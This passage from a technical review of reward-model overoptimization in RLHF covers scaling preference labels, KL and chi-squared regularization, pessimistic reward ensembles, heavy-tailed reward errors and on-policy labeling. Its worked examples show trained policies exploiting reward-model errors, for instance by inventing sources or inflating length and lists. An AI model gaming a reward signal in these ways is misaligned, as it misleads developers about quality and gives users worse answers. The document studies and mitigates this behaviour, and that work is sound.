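P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. On these labels, doubling the data adds about one percentage point of accuracy and doubling the model's size adds half a point, whereas on the summaries doubling the model's size helped more. When Bai and colleagues trained on the summarization data themselves, accuracy changed so sharply between models of a few hundred million and a few billion parameters that they could not fit a simple formula.

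A gain of one point of accuracy per doubling of labels may overstate or understate the benefit to a policy. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on pairs in which both answers had high scores. Optimization depends on those comparisons, so a reward model can have high average accuracy and still be unreliable on the answers the policy is being trained toward.

A developer can also undervalue later labels, which could protect against overoptimization more than their small effect on average accuracy implies. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, using readers' votes as labels. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group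 then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The model first learned that people usually prefer longer answers, and later labels taught it the exceptions. A policy that is learning to write ever longer answers exploits the reward model's mistakes on those exceptions.

The benefit of more data also depended on what Wang and colleagues tested. On answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that missed the question, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with a correct answer, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all the tests, and the smallest improved on none. On matters of taste, no model improved steadily with more data, and the loss sometimes rose.

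Wang and colleagues suspect that the forum voters wanted something different from the people and AI models whose judgments made up the taste tests. When they used their reward models to pick the best of 256 answers, the best amount of training data differed widely between two AI-judged benchmarks. On Alpaca Eval, which favors long answers, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs, but on Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to look for concise answers, results kept improving until 10 million. A developer could therefore conclude that more labels of the same kind help or don't, depending on whose preferences it measures.

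### New prompts or more labels on old ones

A developer can enlarge a dataset by adding prompts or by adding responses to each prompt. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared the two using 11,000 math questions. In one series of datasets, they kept all the questions and raised the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions to each question and raised the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. They then had each reward model pick the best of 4 or 64 answers. Both methods helped, but at equal size the datasets with more questions did better, and the advantage was larger with 64 answers. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the finding may not fully apply to preferences.

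General preference data provides similar evidence for DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on a family of open language models, reports that results improved as the number of unique prompts rose. In a second test, when the team kept 64,000 prompts and added more pairs of answers to them, several benchmark scores fell slightly.

The model of Aouad and colleagues offers one way to understand this. In it, the benefit of more labels depends on pM, the number of comparisons relevant to the next prompt. Further labels on an old prompt increase M, but if they have little bearing on other prompts they lower p, so pM may hardly change. Each step along the √(ln M) curve added new prompts, so a developer who keeps labeling the same prompts will probably gain less than the curve predicts.

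DPO complicates the decision further because adding data can also increase optimization. With a separate reward model, a developer can add labels and leave K unchanged, but in one pass of DPO, every extra pair also trains the policy further. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, describes early stopping as important in preference training, and the team chose the dataset size by comparing benchmark results for several sizes. Its pairs were synthetic, with a strong model's answer preferred to a weak one's. If a larger DPO dataset produces a worse model, the labels may still be good, so the developer should first check whether a shorter run or a tighter limit restores performance.

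### When the count of labels misleads

M counts every label equally, which only makes sense if the new labels are as good as the old. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added 12 million pairs from public datasets to a small, carefully checked starting set without checking the new labels. The resulting reward model was no better than the one they had started with. When they filtered the pairs and corrected labels, scores kept rising as the dataset grew. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the curated collection, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

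The labelers' working conditions also made a difference. Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. When the labelers saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had written guidelines for each pair, as well as search engines and AI assistants for checking facts and code, their labels raised it by 3.2 points. A developer on the flat part of the √(ln M) curve may therefore gain more by improving each label than by collecting twice as many.

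Labels can also record how strong a preference is, as well as which answer won. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a way to train reward models on this strength. With agreement between labelers as the measure of strength, the method matched standard training on the RewardBench 2 benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs. The saving is smaller if the developer has to pay several people to judge each pair to measure their agreement.

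More policy training is a poor substitute for better labels. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning and trained policies on them against fixed reward models. The proxy reward rose throughout, but performance on math and coding improved quickly at first and then barely at all. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. They suggest that errors in the reward model may be the cause.

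## What stronger regularization and pessimism can and cannot do

Since more labels from the original source raise quality so slowly, a developer may prefer to rely less on the reward model it has, most simply by raising λ. Written as a formula, the exact solution of the penalized objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and ∝ stands for the final rescaling.

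Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference gives an ordinary answer 70% of the time, a good one 29% and a bad one 1%. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1, so the reference's average quality is 0.28. The reward model scores the ordinary and good answers correctly but gives the bad one a 2. The table shows the result of training at different values of λ, and its last column shows the result with a reward model that makes no mistakes.

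| λ | Good answer | Bad answer | Average quality | Average quality with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 2% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 60% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 83% | −0.67 | 0.98 |

At λ = 0.2 the policy is much worse than the model it started from. Increasing λ to 0.65 raises the average to 0.50, the best any λ achieves here. But λ applies to every prompt, so the same increase lowers the average from 0.98 to 0.66 on prompts where the reward model is right.

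The bad answer's rarity gives the policy only limited protection. The bad answer is 29 times less likely than the good one under the reference, but it becomes the more likely answer under the policy once λ drops below 0.30. In general, an answer N times rarer than another under the reference becomes equally likely under the policy when its score is higher by λ·ln N. At λ = 0.05, an answer a thousand times rarer needs a lead of only 0.35.

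The formula doesn't account for how reliable a score is, so changing λ only moves the policy along one fixed path, much as Gao and colleagues found in their experiments. To do better than 0.50, the developer has to change the scores.

### Scoring by a low estimate

Pessimism replaces each score with a low estimate of the reward, so that an answer with an uncertain score needs a higher one to compete. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models, an ensemble, and see how far they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, compares three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k of k reward models:

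- mean: r̄(y) = (r₁(y) + … + r_k(y))/k
- worst case: the lowest of r₁(y), …, r_k(y)
- variance penalty: r̄(y) − w·(the variance of r₁(y), …, r_k(y))

The weight w sets how much disagreement between the models lowers an answer's score. The mean score alone is not pessimistic, because one model with a very high score can raise it.

In the three-answer example, suppose five reward models score the bad answer 3, 3, 2.5, 2 and −0.5. Their scores are evenly spaced from 0.8 to 1.2 for the good answer and from −0.2 to 0.2 for the ordinary one. The mean scores for the bad, good and ordinary answers are 2, 1 and 0, so averaging changes nothing. The worst-case scores are −0.5, 0.8 and −0.2, and a policy that uses them at λ = 0.2 gives the good answer 98% of the time. The variance penalty also puts the good answer ahead if w is above about 0.6. But if the bad answer had really been worth 2, the worst-case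 policy would have averaged 0.98, while a policy using the mean scores would have averaged 1.83.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, changing only the output layer's random starting values and the order of the examples. They then tested three ways of combining the five scores in best-of-n, with n up to 12,500. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a variance penalty from the mean showed no overoptimization, but using the mean alone did when the labels were noisy. All three methods scored higher than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages compare scores at the largest n, where some single models were already past their peak,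 so a developer who stopped at a single model's peak would gain less by switching to an ensemble.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic ensemble scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (λ = 0.01) eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed λ = 0.2 to do the same, which considerably reduced quality. The ensemble's benefit persisted with larger reward models and more labels, so a developer who collects new labels can still gain from using an ensemble. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five members.

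The variance penalty may work because it limits how far the policy moves toward answers on which the reward models disagree. When the policy maximized the mean of reward models trained on noisy labels, it moved toward such answers, and the variance between the models grew about 2.5 times during training. With the penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

### Errors that every reward model shares

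An ensemble can reveal only errors on which its members disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how often ensembles miss errors on three tasks, two of which used human preference labels. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore give little indication of how a reward model will behave once a policy optimizes against it.

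Models that shared a pretraining run made similar mistakes. For summaries, the best-of-n win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. The method of combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found an advantage for pessimistic scores. They flipped 25% of the labels, which may explain part of the conflict, since reward models tend to disagree on errors caused by random noise.

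Even the ensembles from five pretraining runs failed in several ways. The policy trained for helpfulness began to write about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they copied from the source. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements. The labelers had slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the reward models extended that preference well past the lengths in the data.

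Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. An answer far from the data can therefore get a high average score with low variance across the ensemble. The choice of judge can also hide overoptimization. Measured overoptimization was lower with a large evaluator trained on the same preference data than with a separate language model that was not trained on those labels.

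Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the lowest score across several reward models means little unless the models share one. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

Most developers cannot afford five pretraining runs. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that save computation by sharing one pretrained network, including several output layers, small add-on weights called LoRA adapters, and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. But in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, the ensemble's most useful diversity came from pretraining its reward models separately.

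### Two kinds of coverage guarantee

Theorists approach the same problem by measuring coverage. If the labeled answers came from the reference policy, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C = the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the answers that π gives

In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the good answer has C = 1/0.29, or about 3.4, and one that always gives the bad answer has C = 100. The error in estimating a policy's quality from M labels grows roughly with √(C/M), so estimating the second policy's quality as accurately as the first's would take about 29 times as many labels.

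A single-policy guarantee depends only on how well the labels cover the policy the developer hopes to match. If they cover a good policy well, the trained policy will be nearly as good, even if they cover other policies badly. An all-policy guarantee is much weaker because it depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

The difference comes from answers that win by luck. If an answer appears in only one comparison and wins, the Bradley–Terry formula fits that label best when the answer's reward is infinite. A dataset with thousands of rarely judged answers will contain many such winners, and a policy that maximizes the estimated reward will choose among them. A pessimistic estimate of the reward would rule them out until they had won more comparisons.

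Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a version of this in 2023 for policies built from a weighted sum of known features. According to Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, their results give ordinary RLHF and DPO only an all-policy guarantee in this setting, while a pessimistic method's error depends on how well the data cover the target policy and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Large language models do not have this simple form, so the result is more useful for understanding the problem than for solving it.

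### Replacing the KL penalty

Huang and colleagues construct a small case in which a KL penalty alone does not supply enough pessimism. With 1,000 labeled comparisons, answer A has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Answers B and C each have a probability of one in 2,000, and one of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0. Answer D has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. There is a 14% chance that neither B nor C appears in any of the comparisons. The labels then provide no evidence about which of the two has the reward of 1, and the reward model may assign it to the wrong one.

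At λ = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy then gives C 96% of the time and has an average reward of 0.02, even though A, which appeared in most comparisons, was an easy alternative. A larger λ would help in this small case, but the policy would also give D more often. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which the failure occurs at every value of λ.

Their remedy is a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage coefficient. The penalty therefore rises directly as coverage worsens. The method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO, replacing ln(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref). In the four-answer case at λ = 0.05, the new policy chooses answer C only 0.5% of the time and has an average value of 0.497, almost that of answer A.

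The change works because it makes the policy respond less strongly to high scores. The ratio π/π_ref grows exponentially with the score under a KL penalty, but only about linearly under the new one. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio can reach exp(R/λ) with KL and at most 1 + R/λ with χPO. For R = 1 and λ = 0.05, the limit falls from 485 million to 21. If an answer is N times rarer than another under π_ref, its score must now be higher by about λ·N for the two to become equally likely, compared with λ·ln N under KL.

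A short calculation explains why this is the right quantity to penalize. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers. A policy with coverage coefficient C can have an average error of about ε·√C, so the reward model may overrate it by that much. The penalty subtracts λ·C. The difference, ε·√C − λ·C, is never more than ε²/(4λ), which limits what any policy can gain by exploiting errors. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because C can be enormous when KL is modest. Up to constants, the loss relative to a target policy with coverage C* is then at most

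ε·√C* + λ·C* + ε²/λ

The middle term is the quality lost to caution, and the last is the damage from overoptimization. Setting λ near ε/√C* balances them, but the developer doesn't know C*. A λ that works without knowledge of C* makes the loss grow with C* rather than √C*.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter policy, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a fixed baseline. The table gives win rates after one, two and four passes over the data.

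| λ | Passes | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapses sharply at the smaller λ, but the same λ regularizes more strongly under χPO, so the rows do not compare equal amounts of regularization. The two methods' best results, 56.5% and 55.8%, differ by less than the margin of error. In this experiment, χPO made a bad choice of λ or training length much less harmful but did not clearly raise the best achievable quality. At λ = 0.05, χPO still declined by the fourth pass.

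The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that no single-policy guarantee is possible for a method that must allow for such cycles, even when the developer has narrowed the possible preference patterns to two.

### Pessimism when the source of the answers is unknown

The argument for χPO assumes that the labeled answers came from the reference policy, which is often untrue of public datasets. UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities an outside developer can't look up. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of policies to avoid needing these probabilities.

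PEPO splits the labels into equal parts and trains one DPO-style policy on each, using LoRA adapters. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any policy assigns to it, apart from a correction for differences in scale, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the policies' probabilities for an answer range from 2% to 30%, the answer gets 2% before rescaling. Rescaling directly would require summing over all possible answers, which is impossible, so PEPO draws an answer from one policy and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest value divided by that policy's own. If the lowest probabilities sum to a quarter across all possible answers, this takes four draws on average. A faster version applies the same rule to each token, or word fragment, as the model writes.

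On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped. The win rate for the token-level version of PEPO rose and then stabilized when the ensemble had enough members. Its best win rate was 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral-7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. An AI judge scored all these comparisons. Barla and colleagues note that χPO's guarantee does not hold on this dataset and that χPO would be expected to do better if the reference policy had written the answers.

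The theorem covers a finite list of prompts and answers, and the number of ensemble members it requires grows with the logarithm of the list's size. For 1,000 prompts with 100 possible answers each and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 67 members. In the experiments, though, two or three were enough, and adding more made two of the models worse because each member had fewer labels to learn from. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks that generalize from one prompt to another, and Barla and colleagues call this gap the most important open question.

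*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) applies the pessimism to the labels instead. For each comparison, it builds a set of plausible probabilities that one answer would win, and trains the policy against the least favorable of them. Because there are only two outcomes, the policy does best by learning the plausible probability closest to 50%. If the range runs from 60% to 90%, that is 60%. If it runs from 45% to 80%, that is 50%, so the policy learns no preference.

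*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) questions whether pessimism is always necessary. It treats preference training as a game between two policies, each trying to give the answer people prefer while paying a KL penalty. It proves that estimation without added pessimism works in this game, with an error bound proportional to one over the number of labels. The bound for earlier pessimistic methods was proportional to one over the square root of that number, so a hundredfold increase in labels cuts the new bound by a factor of 100 and the earlier one by a factor of 10. The result requires the labeled pairs to cover the best policy's answers paired with any answer an opponent might give. The error is also measured against the best penalized policy, so it leaves out the quality lost to the penalty itself. A developer whose data has good coverage may therefore not need pessimism beyond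 an ordinary KL penalty, but whether real datasets have such coverage is a harder question.

### How bad coverage is in practice

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed preference datasets do not cover enough of the answers a trained policy may give for pessimism to work well. It cites training runs by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's exceeded exp(25), or about 72 billion. The error bound for pessimism scales with √(C/M), where C measures how poorly the data cover the policy's answers and M is the number of labels. Using that ratio for C and 300,000 labels for M gives about 490. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error can never exceed 1, so a bound of 490 is uninformative.

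Ye and colleagues also considered using answers from one model to train another. They had the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model answer 15,000 prompts and found that the KL divergence between it and the 2-billion-parameter version averaged 456 nats. The coverage coefficient is at least exp(KL), so it would be at least 10¹⁹⁸ for a target policy that far from the model that wrote the labeled answers.

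These numbers overstate the difficulty in one respect. They compare exact texts, and a long answer can become billions of times more likely through small changes of wording that no reader would care about. A reward model can score a text accurately without having been trained on that exact text. The coverage coefficient in Ye and colleagues' own theorem allows for this. It compares how much plausible preference models can disagree on the policy's answers with how much they disagree on the labeled ones. Ye and colleagues still expect the coefficient to be very large in practice, though the ratios they cite don't measure it. Pessimistic methods may work well despite such figures, but the evidence for that comes from experiments rather than the theorems, which don't give usable numbers for a language model.

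### Rare but enormous errors

The overrated answers discussed so far had scores within a normal range. But Kwa and colleagues prove that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get huge scores while hardly diverging from the reference policy in KL.

Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of an error larger than t in an answer's score is 1/t³. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. If a new policy gives such answers once in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15, but its KL from the reference is only 0.02 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000, the average still rises by about 15, and the KL falls to 0.0003 nats. No KL limit, however strict, rules out this kind of exploitation, because KL is an average and the policy almost never gives the answers with huge errors. If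 the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation one, the same rise would take at least 112 nats.

The coverage coefficient C moves in the opposite direction, rising from about one million for the policy that exploits errors above 10,000 to 100 million for the one that exploits errors above a million. A chi-squared penalty would therefore penalize both heavily. If the errors have a finite standard deviation s, a standard inequality limits the average gain from them to s·√(C − 1). This is another argument for penalizing coverage directly, although Kwa and colleagues did not test such a penalty.

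Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality don't cause this harm under a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, quality grows without bound as λ falls toward zero, provided that quality has no upper limit.

Researchers who had seen light tails in open reward models tested that finding by searching for token sequences with extreme scores under one of the models. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference policy, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so larger errors could still exist elsewhere.

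A developer can also make the tails light by capping the scores. This prevents the exploit described above, but it can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose capped rewards would give it no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

Light-tailed errors can still cause overoptimization if they depend on true quality. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normally distributed, and the reward model scores every answer correctly except those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors on those answers are normally distributed with a mean of zero and twice the standard deviation of quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, because exceptional answers are rarer. As optimization pushes scores higher, the true quality of the policy's answers returns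 to the average. Kwa and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, attribute overoptimization to this general kind of dependence between error and quality.

### What restraint costs and what it leaves unknown

χPO takes little more computation than DPO. With an ensemble of five reward models, the developer has to train all five and run them on every answer during policy training. PEPO shifts the extra computation to when the finished model is used, because every member has to assign a probability to each token the model generates. Its training can be faster than DPO's if the members train in parallel, each on a fraction of the labels. But it doesn't produce a single set of weights, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step of training. A developer who plans to collect labels on the new model and continue training it would need another method.

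The forgone quality is harder to see because the improvements never happen. Under χPO with rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.05, no answer can become more than 21 times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the exact solution is at most ln 21, or about 3 nats, from the reference. At that distance, Aouad and colleagues' bound limits the gain to about 2.5 standard deviations of quality, however many labels the developer buys.

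Heavy regularization can also make a policy more likely to exploit a reward model in later training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes experiments in which a 14-billion-parameter policy trained first on fixed preference data and then against a learned reward. Unexpectedly, policies held closer to their reference in the first stage, with a larger λ, exploited the reward model more in the second. The paper attributes this to the strongly regularized policies having settled into a narrow range of answers, in regions where the reward model had little training data.

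Pessimism may also give the developer no basis for choosing between answers. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives examples in which using a pessimistic estimate leads to a good answer and one in which it fails. In the latter, each of two answers is bad according to some reward function that fits the data, so the pessimistic estimate for both is zero, even though one of them may be excellent.

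The four-answer case from Huang and colleagues has the same difficulty. After 1,000 comparisons that happened to miss B and C, the most careful policy can do no better than choose A, with a reward of 0.5. No penalty or ensemble can determine which of B and C is worth 1, because nobody has judged either. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeler who compares them directly will choose the better one 73% of the time. A majority vote over eleven such labels would identify it with about 95% probability, making a reward of 1 available. To collect those labels, the developer only has to show a labeler both answers, and the reference policy produces each of them once in 2,000 tries.

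## Why labels on the current model's outputs are worth more

As a policy trains against a fixed reward model, it moves toward answers that the reward model scores highly, including some so rare in the original data that nobody judged them. Ziegler and colleagues described this problem in 2019. Their remedy was to keep drawing answers from the policy as it changes, have people compare them, and retrain the reward model. The new labels then cover the answers whose scores are currently influencing the training.

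Suppose that before preference training, a model answering factual questions cites no source 60% of the time, one real source 39.9% of the time, and a dozen invented sources 0.1% of the time. The true qualities of these answers are 0, 1 and −1. The developer has people label 100 pairs. There is an 82% chance that none of the 200 answers contains invented sources, in which case the labels show only that people prefer one source to none. A reward model that generalizes this to "more sources are better" might score the three types 0, 1 and 3.

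At λ = 0.3, the trained policy invents sources in 65% of its answers, and average quality drops from 0.40 to −0.32. The developer picks five pairs of the policy's own answers, each comparing an answer that cites a real source with one that invents sources. About a dozen random pairs would include five like this. Suppose labelers prefer the real source in four of the five. If the old scores were right, labelers would prefer it at least four times out of five in only about one of 1,100 tries. The score gap that best fits the five labels is ln 4, or about 1.4, in favor of the real source, so the score for invented sources falls from 3 to about −0.4. After retraining, 95% of answers cite one real source, and average quality is 0.95. The developer would have needed about 2,500 pairs from the reference policy to get five comparisons involving invented sources.

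### The first experiments, 2017 to 2020

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one test they collected them all at the start, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. A program labeled the clips in this test according to the game's true score, so human error can't explain the failure. The paper attributes it to the reward model learning only part of the true reward from the early clips.

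The agents also trained without a KL penalty. A commenter on the LessWrong post *on learning to summarize* thinks that is enough to explain the failure. If so, regularization could have prevented it.

Ziegler and colleagues used both a KL penalty and human labels. They compared two summarization policies, each trained with 60,000 labels. For the first, the reward model learned only from labels on the original model's summaries. For the second, they retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training, as labels on the changing policy's summaries came in. Labelers preferred the second policy's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a happy or a descriptive style, 5,000 labels of either kind worked equally well. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little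 data.

This is still one of the few comparisons that holds the number of human labels constant, but it is noisy. On Reddit posts, labelers 60% of the time preferred a policy trained with 30,000 labels to the one trained with 60,000. More labels should not make a policy worse, so differences between training runs may be nearly as large as the measured benefit of fresh labels.

Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches, on summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, people and various baseline models. They then optimized policies increasingly hard against one fixed reward model. As optimization increased, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

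### How coverage improves from batch to batch

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) argues that a fixed dataset can hardly cover the possible answers well enough to guarantee that ordinary RLHF or DPO reaches the best policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun et al., 2026) calculates how many fewer labels a developer needs when labeling the current policy's answers instead.

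In this analysis, the target policy is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective under the true reward. Coverage is measured through an answer's features, the properties that determine its reward. A coverage coefficient of C = 1,000 means that the variance of some combination of features is 1,000 times smaller among the labeled answers than among the target policy's answers. For example, if nearly all the labeled answers cite the same number of sources, comparing them reveals little about how much that number affects the reward.

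With M labels on the reference policy's answers, no training method can guarantee an error much below √(C/M) in the worst case. On-policy DPO starts with the same poor coverage, but training on its first batch of labels moves the policy part of the way to the target. A policy nearer the target produces answers that cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative even if it is no larger. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

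A simplified version of their calculation shows how fast this can be. Ignoring constants, a batch of n labels reduces the distance to the target to about √(C/n) of its original value, where C is the coverage coefficient of the policy that wrote the answers. Suppose C starts at 1,000 and falls exponentially to 1 as the policy approaches the target. With 4,000 labels in each batch, the results are:

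| Batch | C for the labeled answers | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 32 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.7% |

Using all 16,000 labels on the reference policy's answers would leave 25% of the distance. The fourth batch helps little because coverage is already good, and only a larger batch would reduce the error much further. If the first batch has fewer than 1,000 labels, √(C/n) is above 1, so the formula doesn't guarantee any progress and coverage may never improve. The theorem similarly requires each batch to exceed a threshold proportional to the initial C.

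To come within ε of the target, offline training needs about C/ε² labels. On-policy DPO needs about C·ln(R/ε) or R²/ε² labels, whichever is larger, where R is the greatest possible starting distance. The paper's introduction gives only the first term, shortened to C·ln(1/ε). For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this shortened formula gives about 4,600 labels, compared with 10 million for offline training.

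The figure of 4,600 is too low, however, because it accounts only for poor coverage. In this theory C can't exceed e^(2R), so a C of 1,000 requires an R of at least 3.5. R²/ε² is then about 120,000. The reduction is closer to a factor of 80 than 2,000, and it shrinks if R is larger. These numbers ignore constants, some of them large, so they show how the two approaches scale but not how many labels a developer would need.

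Under a somewhat stronger assumption about how quickly coverage improves, the batches can differ in size. The first has to be large because coverage is poor, and the last has to be large for precision, but those in between can be much smaller. The total is then roughly the first and last batches combined.

### What the theory assumes and what its experiments found

The proof applies to policies whose log-probabilities differ from the reference policy's by a weighted sum of fixed, known features, and it assumes the target policy is one of them. A language model learns its features, which change during training, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to language models.

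The labels must also follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with the true rewards. If the labeler is biased, on-policy DPO converges to the biased preferences. On-policy DPO also still has to find good answers before it can learn from them. If the reference policy almost never gives an excellent answer, the first batch will probably miss it, and training may not make later policies more likely to give it.

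Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on Reddit summaries with a small Pythia model, using a larger reward model as the labeler. They collected new summaries and labels in each of five rounds. For comparison, they trained another policy for five passes over the first round's data. The on-policy version improved quickly, while the other leveled off early and got worse after the first pass.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general chat. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0% before training. Offline training, with three passes over a fixed set of answers, raised it to 41.3%. Three on-policy rounds gave 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, so on-policy training did better only once the model began learning from answers it had generated after an update. The offline model scored more than a point higher on two of the six tests of general ability, ARC and TruthfulQA.

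In the summarization test, the on-policy version had about five times as many labels as the offline version. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of fresh labels from the benefit of more labels. It also used no human labels, so it doesn't show how well the method works when labelers disagree or make mistakes.

Another method, REBEL, trains the policy to match differences between reward-model scores. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, despite new answers. REBEL measures drift from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference, so after K rounds of perfect optimization, the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(K·r/λ), as if the developer had trained once with λ divided by K. Resetting the reference policy each round therefore weakens the regularization, even if λ never changes.

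### Designing comparisons in advance

Kim and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and half from a fixed set of prompts and answers that the developer designs before training. The developer chooses the comparisons in this set to make the largest uncertainty in any answer's score as small as possible. In the earlier example, the set would include answers with many sources, although the reference policy almost never writes them.

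Two rounds of labeling are enough. The designed comparisons in the first round roughly estimate every feature's value, which is sufficient to produce a policy with good coverage. The second round refines the estimate using that policy's answers. The number of labels needed grows as d·R²/ε², where d is the number of features, and no longer increases when the reference policy has poor coverage. According to Kim and colleagues, the earlier method of Xiong and colleagues needs a number of rounds that grows with d.

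Fewer rounds would help a developer who waits weeks for each batch of human labels. But the design requires a known set of features and a calculation over the possible answers to every prompt, and that calculation has to be approximated for free text. Kim and colleagues did not test the design on a language model.

### Fresh answers without fresh labels

Most comparisons of online and offline training use no new human judgments. In the online version, the model generates new answers, but a fixed reward model compares them. These studies measure the benefit of training on new answers, which may be quite different from the benefit of asking people to compare them.

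Tang and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the fixed proxy model on the online policy's answers. Accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data, which is direct evidence of the mechanism in the opening example. Online training still did better at the same KL, so they looked for other reasons for its advantage.

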